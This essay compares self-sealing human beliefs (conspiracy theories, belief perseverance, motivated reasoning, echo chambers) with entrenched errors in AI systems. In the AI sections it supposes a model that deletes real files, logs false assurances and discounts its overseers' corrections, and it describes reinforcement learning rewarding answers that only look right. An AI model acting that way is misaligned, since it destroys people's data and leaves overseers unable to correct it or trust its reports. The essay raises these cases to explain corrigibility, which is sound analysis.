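# Self-sealing beliefs in people and entrenched errors in AI systems

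## What is a self-sealing belief, and what would its counterpart in an AI be?

A self-sealing belief deflects evidence and criticism against it, or turns them into support, because of either its structure or the way a person holds it. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such beliefs mostly in conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and closed ideologies. Some AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, have a related worry that a system that learns from data could pick up a mistake that disables the means of finding it.

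On February 21, 1942, eleven weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, California attorney general Earl Warren testified to a congressional committee in favor of removing people of Japanese descent from the coast. The FBI and the military had found no evidence of sabotage (Los Angeles Times, 2021). Warren called the absence of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and concluded that the saboteurs were waiting for a set date, according to the testimony reprinted on Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren*. His belief was self-sealing because he treated the absence of sabotage as confirmation, just as he would have treated sabotage itself. Congressmen repeated his argument, according to the National Park Service.

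This reasoning is partly sound, which may be part of why it persuaded people. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an observer in December 1941 gives a 10% chance to a coordinated attack that saboteurs are holding back, 20% to scattered sabotage beginning at once, and 70% to no sabotage. Eleven quiet weeks are certain if the attack is on hold or nobody plans anything, but have, say, a one in four chance if scattered sabotage is under way. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The held-back attack goes from 10% to about 12%, so the quiet does make it slightly more likely. But the chance of any sabotage drops from 30% to about 18%. Warren inferred that sabotage would be timed if it came, but missed the larger inference that it was now less likely to come.

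### Sealed, stubborn and false

Sunstein and Vermeule (2008), in *Conspiracy Theories*, say that conspiracy theories have a "self-sealing quality" because believers may treat attempts to dispel a theory as further proof of it. Boudry and Hofhuis (2023), in *On Epistemic Black Holes*, describe belief systems that go further and predict that evidence for them will be missing, because they posit intelligent agents who evade detection. Warren's belief in waiting saboteurs fits this description.

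A self-sealing belief can be true or false. In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, Napolitano (2021) imagines someone who thinks that acupuncture could cure most common diseases and that drug companies have hidden the proof. The supposed cover-up would explain away a good deal of contrary evidence. Yet this believer might still waver on learning that the original source was unreliable, or when acupuncture failed to cure the flu, so the belief is still open. It would become what Napolitano calls self-insulated if the believer used the conspiracy to dismiss every piece of contrary evidence that could turn up in normal circumstances, which exclude time travel and all-knowing oracles. On this account, one person can hold a theory openly while another holds the same theory in a self-insulated way. Someone who correctly guessed in 1972 that the White House was covering up a burglary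 also had a sealed belief if no investigation could have changed his mind.

Stubbornness is different. A stubborn person wants more evidence than most people, and wants it for longer, but contrary evidence still moves them in the right direction. Some stubbornness is healthy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet rather than give up Newton's theory, and they used the proposal to work out where to point a telescope. Philosophers of science have long accepted that researchers surround a theory's core claims with auxiliary assumptions, which they revise first when the evidence conflicts with the theory. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), a study of pseudoscience, locates the problem in additions that only protect the core. Philosophers still dispute how many real believers meet a standard as strict as Napolitano's.

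People can also give up a self-sealing belief. Warren later said that he had "deeply regretted" the removal order and his testimony for it. The Virginia Quarterly Review quotes his reasons, which were that the order offended against American ideas of freedom, that he kept thinking of the children taken from their homes, and that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty". He no longer treated the lack of evidence as a sign of disloyalty. Napolitano's account allows for such a change of heart as long as contrary evidence isn't what causes it, and much of what Warren cited was moral.

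### Protection from outside and from inside

Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways a belief system can be protected from refutation. One is an immunizing strategy, an argument that defenders add from outside the system. Boudry gives horoscopes as an example. Astrology doesn't require vague wording, but an astrologer who writes vaguely can match the forecast to almost any later event, and readers remember the matches.

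An epistemic defense mechanism also protects a belief system from criticism, but it is part of the system itself. Sigmund Freud held that everyone has repressed wishes and resists their discovery. It follows that people who hear about psychoanalysis will resist it too, by raising intellectual objections. Anyone who accepts Freud's model of the mind therefore already has an answer to its critics, without having to add one.

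The two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, as Boudry himself concludes. Vague wording is now so common in astrology that it is hard to tell which parts are doctrine and which are excuse, and an improvised excuse can later become doctrine. Boudry also warns against reading too much into words like "strategy", because believers need not plan their defenses. A defense may be convenient simply because it follows from the internal logic of the belief.

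Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, describe interpretive blindness, a condition in which a learner can no longer learn. The learner's background beliefs shape how it interprets what it hears, and that interpretation in turn affects the beliefs. They derive the condition from Bayesian inference and what they argue are mild assumptions. They consider it a special problem for anyone who gets information only from text or conversation, which is close to a description of a language model. Because the derivation concerns idealized learners, it does not show that any actual model has this condition, but it does remove one reason for thinking that only human psychology could produce it.

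### How a learned system comes to hold something like a belief

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are arbitrary when training begins. The training program feeds the model a passage from a book or website and checks the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would have raised that probability, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After enough repetitions, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although no programmer entered the fact and no single weight contains it. The weights then stay the same between conversations until someone trains the model further.

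Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person, a program that runs tests, or another model scores the attempt. Training then changes the model's weights to make the kinds of behavior that scored well more frequent. Because training responds only to the score, if a scorer gives a wrong answer full marks because it looks right, the model will learn to give more wrong answers that look right.

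A model can also take in information through its context, without any change to its weights. The context is the text available to the model during one conversation or task, including instructions, documents, tool results, and its own earlier output. If a user mentions that a customer is called Ortiz, the model will use that name for the rest of the conversation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so the model can make a guess early on and later use it as a premise.

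Suppose a model is tidying up a company's server, and early in its chain of thought it writes that the server is only a practice copy. It skips the backup and deletes files freely, and when someone asks, it replies that nothing real is at stake. We can say that the model believes the server is a practice copy, which for now is shorthand for how it answers and acts. This leaves open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Theorists already describe groups in a similar way. *Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation* defines epistemic immunity as the robustness with which an entity resists such things as questioning certain ideas or believing certain sources, and its examples of entities include communities and nations. The shorthand fails when a model's answers and actions point to different beliefs, for example if it says that the server is real but keeps deleting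 files.

### Where an error can persist

The mistake about the server could persist in three places, and each calls for a different repair.

- **One context.** The model wrote the assumption down, and every later step takes it as given. Starting a fresh conversation removes it, unless the model saved the assumption in notes that it will read next time.
- **The weights.** Perhaps reinforcement learning took place almost entirely on practice servers, where carelessness cost nothing. The model then starts every new conversation already inclined to treat servers as practice copies. A restart does no good. The developers have to train the model again, and before that they have to notice.
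- **The data or judgments passed to a later round of training.** Developers use models to write training examples and to grade the work of other models. A model with this inclination might mark down a successor for wasting time on backups, and the successor would learn the inclination from its grades. Retiring the first model would leave the error alive in the second.

Training can turn a model's one-off excuse into a habit, much as an astrologer's excuse can become part of astrological doctrine. A model may make up a reason for ignoring a warning in a single chain of thought, which is roughly an immunizing strategy. If the attempt scores well and training reinforces it, later versions may tend to produce such reasons unprompted, which looks more like a built-in defense mechanism. The parallel is loose, since nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a doctrine.

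### Corrigibility and entrenched errors

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. A corrigible system lets them stop it, change its instructions or retrain it, and helps them, for instance by reporting possible faults in itself. Some researchers hope that a sufficiently corrigible system would help repair its remaining flaws.

An entrenched error is a mistake in an AI system that persists because it weakens the processes that would correct it. A model that deletes real files because it assumes it is in an exercise has made an ordinary error, however serious, because the missing files will reveal the mistake. The assumption becomes entrenched if it also leads the model to treat the operator's urgent message as part of the exercise, or to record in its log that all is well.

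If ten independent reviews each have a one-in-five chance of catching an ordinary error, the error survives all ten about 11% of the time. An error that lowers each review's chance of catching it to one in a hundred survives about 90% of the time. Other errors that the same reviews would have caught may also survive, and after ten clean reviews the developers have grounds to trust the system more.

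### Four features to compare

Four features of self-sealing in people can help identify it in machines. The machine column lists what would count as a counterpart to each feature, whether or not any system behaves this way.

| Feature | In people | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence gets a new interpretation | Warren reads the lack of sabotage as a sign of a plot | A model reads a real customer's complaint as part of a simulation |
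| Critics lose their credibility | Freud traces objections to the critic's own repressions | A model discounts its overseer's correction because it takes the overseer to be confused |
| Disconfirming tests do not take place | A healer refuses to perform in front of skeptics | A model skips the check that would show whether a server is real |
| A drive or pressure favors the conclusion | The healer's income depends on the cure | Training rewarded finished tasks, and the conclusion allows the task to continue |

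Boudry gives a historical example of the refusal to perform. Joseph Deleuze instructed magnetizers, healers who claimed to work through an invisible fluid, never to magnetize "before inquisitive persons". The magnetizers believed that a skeptic's presence weakened the fluid, which both explained past failures and prevented further tests.

The features can occur separately. Warren's testimony had the first and nearly had the third. The Los Angeles Times reports that when a committee member asked whether one could tell which of the American-born residents were loyal, Warren answered that "there is no way". His answer left no test that a loyal person could pass. Similarly, a model could misread a warning without distrusting whoever sent it, or skip a check only because its instructions didn't call for one.

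The pressure toward a conclusion matters most when developers choose a remedy. If a model misreads a warning because the wording was ambiguous, a clearer warning may be enough. If training rewarded the misreading, the model may respond to a clearer warning with a more ingenious misreading, and the developers have to find and change what they were rewarding.

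## How do people keep a belief when the evidence goes against it?

People can keep a mistaken belief without wanting it to be true. In one well-known experiment, students kept believing a claim about firefighters after the experimenters admitted making up all the evidence for it. Few of the students can have had a stake in the subject. In other cases, wishes or loyalties do seem to bias people's reasoning. Psychologists have studied these mechanisms separately for decades, and the evidence for some of them is now much weaker than their fame suggests.

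### Belief perseverance

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) points out that it is usually hard to say how far a challenge should shift someone's opinion. But if all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious, the belief should return to what it was before the person saw that evidence.

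Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake. The participants, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then heard that they had done well or badly. The experimenters later told them that these results had been fixed in advance. Participants understood this, but those who had heard that they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had heard that they did badly. Observers who had watched the test and overheard the admission made the same mistake about the participants, even though their own pride was not at stake. Explaining belief perseverance itself, as well as the faked score, generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

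Anderson and his colleagues studied why such a belief persists. In the second of their two experiments, 60 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, and saw how each had answered questions that offered a risky and a cautious option. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters then told most students that both firefighters were invented. Finally, every student estimated how often good and bad firefighters would take the risky option on five new questions. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

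| | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious man succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told that the cases were invented | +42 | −39 | 81 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | +37 | −31 | 68 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | +26 | −10 | 36 |

The gap would have shrunk to about zero if the admission had worked completely. Nearly half of it remained among students who hadn't written an explanation, and more than four fifths remained among those who had. A student who has written that a firefighter must dare to enter a burning building now has a reason that doesn't depend on the two invented cases. One participant warned the experimenters that their study would fail, because nobody could ever believe the opposite relationship.

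Each group had only ten students, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Anderson and colleagues grant that some perseverance may be reasonable, since thinking about firefighters can bring real evidence to mind. But students in the two halves of the experiment ended up with opposite beliefs about the same occupation, and they could not both be right.

### Biased assimilation

In everyday disputes, the evidence is more often mixed than made up. Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence that agrees with one's beliefs as stronger than equally good evidence that doesn't. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment, all Stanford students with firm views. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.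 One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. They varied which method went with which result, so that neither side could prefer a conclusion merely because its method was better.

The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Opponents were harsher on the study that contradicted them, but they rated even the one on their own side slightly below the midpoint. That doesn't quite fit the conclusion Lord and his colleagues drew, that people accept confirming evidence "at face value".

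The experiment became famous for a second result, attitude polarization. After reading the same two studies, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favorable to capital punishment, and opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less favorable. After reading the details and criticisms of the study that found no deterrence, supporters said that the study had made them 0.7 points more favorable to capital punishment. If these self-reports were accurate, evidence against the supporters' belief had strengthened it.

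People who report that their attitudes have polarized may be wrong. Guess and Coppock (2020) report that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and they also observed polarization in the changes that people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call genuine polarization "real but infrequent". These findings are compatible if a few individuals polarize but the group average does not.

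A second weakness is that the 1979 experiment had no control group. Everyone read one study on each side, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of either study. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure in 2014 with 118 people online and got nearly the same ratings and the same self-reported polarization. As part of the same larger experiment, they randomly assigned other participants to receive different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received, so people can think poorly of a study and still be slightly persuaded by it.

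In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston corrected biased assimilation by telling some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did not correct it.

### Motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, unlike the processes described above, people lean toward the conclusion they want or are rewarded for reaching. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda gathered the evidence for it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In one of her experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's consumption made no difference to how convincing they found it. In a follow-up, women showed this pattern only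 when the article described the health risk as serious.

Kunda also argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they find enough support for it. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and their wish affects which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply, usually without their noticing. In one study she describes, students who read that extraverts are more successful then rated themselves as more extraverted. But the introverts still rated themselves well below the extraverts, because a lifetime of memories contradicted the conclusion they wanted.

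Heavy coffee drinkers might also have had honest reasons to doubt the article, such as years of drinking coffee in good health. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) ruled out that kind of explanation in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by assigning the motive at random. Pairs of participants received the same file on an accident lawsuit, and one bargained for the injured man while the other bargained for the defendant. Before bargaining, each predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those on the injured man's side predicted higher awards. When participants knew their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Much of the bias seems to have arisen while people were reading the evidence, and those who had already read it were less able to interpret it in their own favor.

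### Loyalty to a group, or a different starting point?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often keep a belief against the evidence because they want to stay in good standing with their group. They accept or dismiss evidence according to whether it fits the group's position, which he calls identity-protective cognition. This can serve the individual well. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but he may lose the trust of his friends and colleagues if his opinion offends them.

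In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and his colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of numbers. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse overall, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but the large 223 makes the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the number of cities where crime fell or rose, with and without a ban on concealed handguns. In this version, people found the right answer more often when it suited their politics, and the partisan gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan suggests that skilled reasoners check the obvious answer mainly when they dislike it.

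The claim that numerical ability is linked to politically motivated reasoning has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between the two in a large probability sample of Americans.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise a more general objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). An unwelcome result is usually also surprising, and many experimental designs cannot separate the two. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 40 pounds, he will doubt the scale, whatever he would like to weigh. Similarly, someone who has long believed that gun bans fail has a reason to suspect an error in a table that shows one working. Experimenters can randomly assign the result but not a person's politics, which brings both loyalties and earlier beliefs. Some theorists go further and model much of this behavior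 as correct Bayesian updating.

Changing who endorses a claim does not fully separate loyalty from reasonable inference. In Cohen (2003), *Party Over Policy*, students judged a welfare proposal largely by which party they thought had backed it, even though its content stayed the same. They may have been acting out of loyalty, but a busy voter may also reasonably treat the endorsement as a clue that the proposal fits her values. Motives may well be at work in all these experiments, but a partisan gap in how people judge a claim is not enough to show that they are.

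### Ways of dismissing an unwelcome finding

A recent set of experiments tries to get around the objection by asking about judgments that earlier beliefs should hardly affect. Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, had 7,040 people read research summaries that differed only in who looked good. One summary, for example, called liberals more intolerant than conservatives in one version and said the reverse in the other. A liberal might reasonably doubt that liberals are more intolerant, but has less reason to find that version less clearly written or to decide that data could never settle the question.

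The first two experiments, with about 1,000 people in all, gave some evidence that an offensive result made people more willing to say that research could not answer the question. In the second experiment, however, changing the result had almost no effect on how confusing people found the text. In the next two, with about 4,000 people, an offensive result made people both more willing to say that research could not answer the question and more likely to find the text confusing. In the larger of these, liberals and conservatives whose own side looked bad also gave more weight to personal experience over data and reported slightly less trust in science.

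The last experiment added complaints that contradict one another. According to Clark and colleagues, offended participants were more likely to agree that the sample was too small and also that anecdotes are more informative than data, or that the researchers were unintelligent and also crafty manipulators. But participants rated one half of each contradictory pair after the first summary and the other half after a second summary on a different topic, so nobody rated both halves for the same finding. Clark and colleagues had also written the complaints themselves. Someone who disliked a study may therefore have agreed with whatever criticism they were shown, without holding two incompatible views. The experiments are better evidence that people who dislike a study's conclusion judge its clarity and methods more harshly than that people reason in contradictions.

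### *When Prophecy Fails*

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster.

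*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that a group which had avoided publicity began to seek it after its prophecy failed, and tried harder than before to win converts. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. In Alcock's retelling (*Belief in the Face of Contrary Evidence*, 2018), the followers had given up jobs and possessions and put up with ridicule, so they could either admit they had been foolish or believe their faith had saved the world. On this theory, the support of fellow believers made the second option possible.

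Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been looking for converts for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, published the prophecy in a magazine in September 1954. The researchers' notes from before the flood date describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over five visiting boys. If the group was already recruiting, its recruiting afterwards is poor evidence that the failed prophecy increased its zeal.

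The researchers also helped produce the behavior they described. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. When he returned and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and began to write the message about the reprieve. Another observer had joined the group with an invented dream about a rescue from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. The researchers thus kept giving the believers false evidence for their belief, which helped them hold out against the evidence that it was wrong.

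Kelly also argues that belief in the prophecy quickly died. The group dissolved, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She never defends the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly calls this recanting, but her remark to the magazine could just as well be a new reinterpretation. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly grants that members kept up the belief for some days, that he found no record of Laughead or his wife formally recanting, and that all three went on believing in messages from space. They gave up the prediction of a flood but kept their belief in aliens, much as scientists give up an auxiliary assumption to save a theory.

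The prediction about recruiting has also failed in other groups. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prophecy brought no burst of recruiting, or even reduced it. Dissonance theory has other support, mostly from laboratories, but a repeat of one of its standard experiments did not find an effect the theory predicts. In the repeat, run by 39 laboratories and published by Vaidis and colleagues in 2024, people wrote essays against their own opinions. This shifted their attitudes somewhat, but people who felt free to refuse did not shift more than those who felt they had no choice, as the theory predicts they should.

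### The backfire effect

For several years, many journalists and researchers worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. This idea became known as the backfire effect, mainly through *When Corrections Fail* (2010) by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In their first experiment, students read a mock news story about President George W. Bush's case for the Iraq war. Some students' version also reported an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded. Among conservative students, about a third of those who read the story without the correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with nearly two thirds of those who read it with the correction.

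That comparison involved only a few dozen conservatives. A second experiment did not replicate the effect on Iraq for conservatives as a whole, but did find one for a correction about tax cuts. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing polarized topics where backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that produced it.

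*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter, found that correcting false claims by Donald Trump made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but barely changed how favorably they viewed him. Nyhan has since argued that misperceptions last partly because the effect of a correction fades and politicians keep repeating the claim.

### How far people move

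In most of the controlled experiments, people move toward the evidence. It is harder to establish whether they move far enough, because there is seldom agreement on how much one study of the death penalty should count. The firefighter experiment avoids this problem, because its evidence should have counted for nothing once the experimenters retracted it. Nearly half of the evidence's effect still remained among students who had written no explanation.

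Evidence also changes some beliefs more than others. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), 187 undergraduates received information on only one side of the death penalty debate. Opponents of the death penalty became less opposed, but supporters showed no significant change. The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, attribute such differences to what a belief means to the person who holds it. Someone who thinks the Amazon is the longest river will readily accept that the Nile is longer, but people tend to reject information that threatens how they see themselves. They support this partly with a study of 86 countries, in which partisanship was about six percentage points higher just before an election, when information about candidates is most plentiful. That evidence is indirect, since campaigns also try to stir up loyalty.

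The account fits how scientists responded to the first moon rocks brought back to Earth. Alcock describes interviews that the sociologist Ian Mitroff held with 42 scientists before and after the rocks were analyzed. When the data contradicted their predictions, the experimentalists revised their views, while the theoreticians tended to look for an interpretation of the data that agreed with their predictions.

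## How do conspiracy theories and closed ideologies turn criticism into support?

A conspiracy theory's claims can protect it from contrary evidence even when its believers reason no worse than anyone else. Because the theory concerns people with a motive to deceive, believers can suspect that a witness lied or that someone forged a document. Scientists who dislike what a moon rock shows can reinterpret the data, but the rock has no motive to deceive them. A group of believers can add to the theory's protection by teaching its members whom to distrust.

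### Epistemic black holes

Boudry and Hofhuis call a belief system an "epistemic black hole" if it posits agents who deliberately evade detection. Boudry (2022) works out this logic for conspiracy theories in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*.

Some people believe that Lee Harvey Oswald killed President John F. Kennedy on somebody's orders. Whoever gave the orders would have tried to destroy the evidence, so believers expect to find little of it. The plotters might also have planted signs that Oswald acted alone, so evidence for the official account doesn't surprise believers either. In 1964 a commission led by Earl Warren, the same man who had testified about sabotage in 1942, concluded that Oswald did act alone. Believers can answer that the commission joined the cover-up or chose to ignore it. Anyone who defends the commission then looks to them like an accomplice or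 someone who has been fooled.

Boudry finds these answers so treacherous because they follow from the theory itself, whereas an ad hoc excuse serves only to rescue a theory. If conspirators exist, they probably would hide their tracks and mislead investigators. The answers are epistemic defense mechanisms in the sense used earlier, much like Freud's explanation of why people object to psychoanalysis.

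Believers can even treat criticism as support for their belief. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery from Czarist Russia, claims to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. When critics exposed the forgery, many of the book's admirers concluded that Jews were trying to discredit a leaked document, and they took stronger evidence against the book as a sign of the supposed plotters' power.

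The drawback of this protection is that it works equally well for rival theories. A believer who can excuse the lack of evidence for a Mafia plot against Kennedy can excuse it for a Cuban plot too. Even a proven conspiracy like Watergate can have a rival theory, in which Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the break-in and the cover-up to remove him. Boudry and Hofhuis consider this arbitrariness the most important weakness of epistemic black holes, since a believer who has explained away all the evidence has none left for choosing among the alternatives.

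### When missing evidence should count

Real conspirators do hide evidence, so investigators need some way to tell when to drop a suspicion. Boudry starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event usually leaves many separate traces, any few of which are enough to reveal it. A burglar who wipes away his fingerprints still has to remove each of his footprints. A plot that involves many people over many weeks should leave far more traces than a burglary.

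Al-Qaeda, for example, tried to keep its plans for the attacks of September 11, 2001 secret, yet the CIA and FBI could have worked out the plot beforehand if they had shared their information. By the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible. The rival theory holds that the American government brought down the Twin Towers with explosives, which would have taken weeks of preparation inside two occupied buildings. Thousands of motivated people have looked for traces of that work and found no document, phone record or confession.

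Early in an investigation, a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked properly. Later, the believer has to conclude either that there was no plot, because a competent search would have found it by now, or that the searchers were part of it. But if they were part of it, the plot was larger than it first seemed and should have left even more traces, so the believer needs a still larger plot to explain why nobody has found those.

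Some invented numbers show how much this lowers a theory's probability. Suppose that a small plot has a 10% chance of being real, and that any honest inquiry would uncover it. Three inquiries find nothing. If the plotters had a 10% chance of controlling each inquiry, independently of the others, the chance that the plot is real falls to about one in 9,000. It falls much less for someone who already thinks that such inquiries are usually corrupt, so the result depends heavily on how much a person trusts them.

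Boudry's rule of thumb is to give up a conspiracy theory once defending it requires assuming extraordinarily clever and powerful conspirators. He adds that missing evidence counts more heavily against a theory in an open society, where whistleblowers face less danger and may gain fame or money, than in a dictatorship that can silence them.

Defenders of conspiracy theories reply that we know only about conspiracies that somebody exposed, so our sample leaves out any that succeeded completely. That is a fair point, and it should make historians less confident that large plots always fail. But it isn't evidence for any particular plot, and a believer can stretch it to explain the exposed plots too, by supposing that the real conspirators let the public discover Watergate to give it a false sense of security.

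### Defenses without a designer

A belief system can have defenses that look cleverly designed even if nobody designed them. In *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014) explain this by cultural selection. People care at least moderately about evidence, so a doctrine that looks plainly false tends to lose followers. A doctrine without good evidence can still last if it gives people reasons to dismiss the evidence against it. Over time, the surviving doctrines accumulate such reasons.

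Two healers might teach the same useless cure, but only one happens to mention that it fails in front of skeptics. After a failed public demonstration, that healer's pupils would stay and later teach pupils of their own, while the other healer's pupils would drift away. A generation later, the remark about skeptics would be part of the doctrine, although nobody added it to protect the cure. The philosopher Konrad Talmont-Kaminski points out that beliefs can also survive because a taboo discourages people from testing them, or because nobody has the tools to do so.

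People may also be predisposed to believe such ideas. Boudry's essay *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) compares the human suspicion of plots to a smoke detector. Missing a real plot could be fatal, while a false alarm usually does little harm, so evolution may have favored people who suspected too many plots. Believing in one plot then makes the next more plausible. Someone who thinks the authorities faked the moon landing and got away with it has some reason to doubt what they say about other events.

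Witch-hunts are the most striking case Boudry and Hofhuis discuss. Historians have argued convincingly that the persecutors really believed in witches and had no hidden agenda. Yet ideas about witchcraft seem almost designed to keep the hunts going. In *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, Hofhuis and Boudry propose that ideas that happened to increase persecution survived and accumulated for that reason. For example, jurists came to regard witchcraft as an exceptional crime that justified exceptional methods of investigation, including torture. Suspects under torture confessed and named others, and their confessions looked like evidence of a widespread threat.

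Nautilus' *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral?* includes an objection to this account, which is that torture and confession could have reinforced each other without any competition among ideas. To show that selection shaped the doctrine, historians would need evidence that milder ideas about witches also circulated and died out because they led to fewer trials. The feedback between torture and confession is much better established than the evolutionary explanation of its origin.

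Science is also a product of many biased minds. Boudry and colleagues quote the philosopher David Hull's observation that scientists rarely refute their own favorite hypotheses, especially after publishing them. Their rivals are glad to do it instead. A group can therefore correct its members' errors if it rewards people for finding them, but errors go uncorrected in a group that treats fault-finding as a sign of bad character.

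### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps only because their friends all read the same news. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust everyone outside. They may hear outsiders constantly and know the opposing arguments well, but they give those arguments no weight.

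New information can burst a bubble, because its members have no particular reason to reject what they hear, but in an echo chamber the same information may deepen the distrust. Suppose a leader tells followers, "The newspapers will attack us, because they are afraid of what we know." When a newspaper publishes a critical article, the prediction comes true whether the article is accurate or dishonest. The followers therefore come to trust the leader more without learning whether the criticism is right.

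Nguyen therefore thinks that escape usually requires a change in whom a person trusts. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and was being prepared for leadership in the movement. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson invited Black to regular Sabbath dinners. They became friends, and Black eventually rejected white nationalism publicly. One story can't show how often this works, but it does show that a way out can begin with friendship rather than with an argument the group has already taught its members to dismiss.

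Many writers use "echo chamber" for both kinds of community. For instance, *Belief traps* (Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to friends who share news on social media and so see less that challenges their views, a group that is a bubble in Nguyen's terms.

### Closed minds and the need for closure

The trouble may lie in the community or in the person. Nguyen's 2022 address *Hostile Epistemology* describes vice epistemology, an approach that attributes much of the spread of misinformation to people's bad intellectual character. Psychologists were looking for such differences between people long before social media.

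In *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), the social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined an open mind by the ability to judge information on its merits, separately from who supplied it. People with closed minds tend to accept a claim because the right authority made it and reject it if it comes from the wrong side. Earlier research on authoritarianism had concentrated on the political right, so Rokeach wanted a dogmatism scale that would apply to any ideology, on which a committed communist and a committed fascist could both score high.

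Arie Kruglanski studied a different tendency, the need for closure, which is the desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. In 1996, he and Donna Webster described how people with a high need for closure seize on an early answer and then freeze on it, giving little attention to what comes later. Some people have more of this need than others, but noise, tiredness and time pressure can raise it in anyone.

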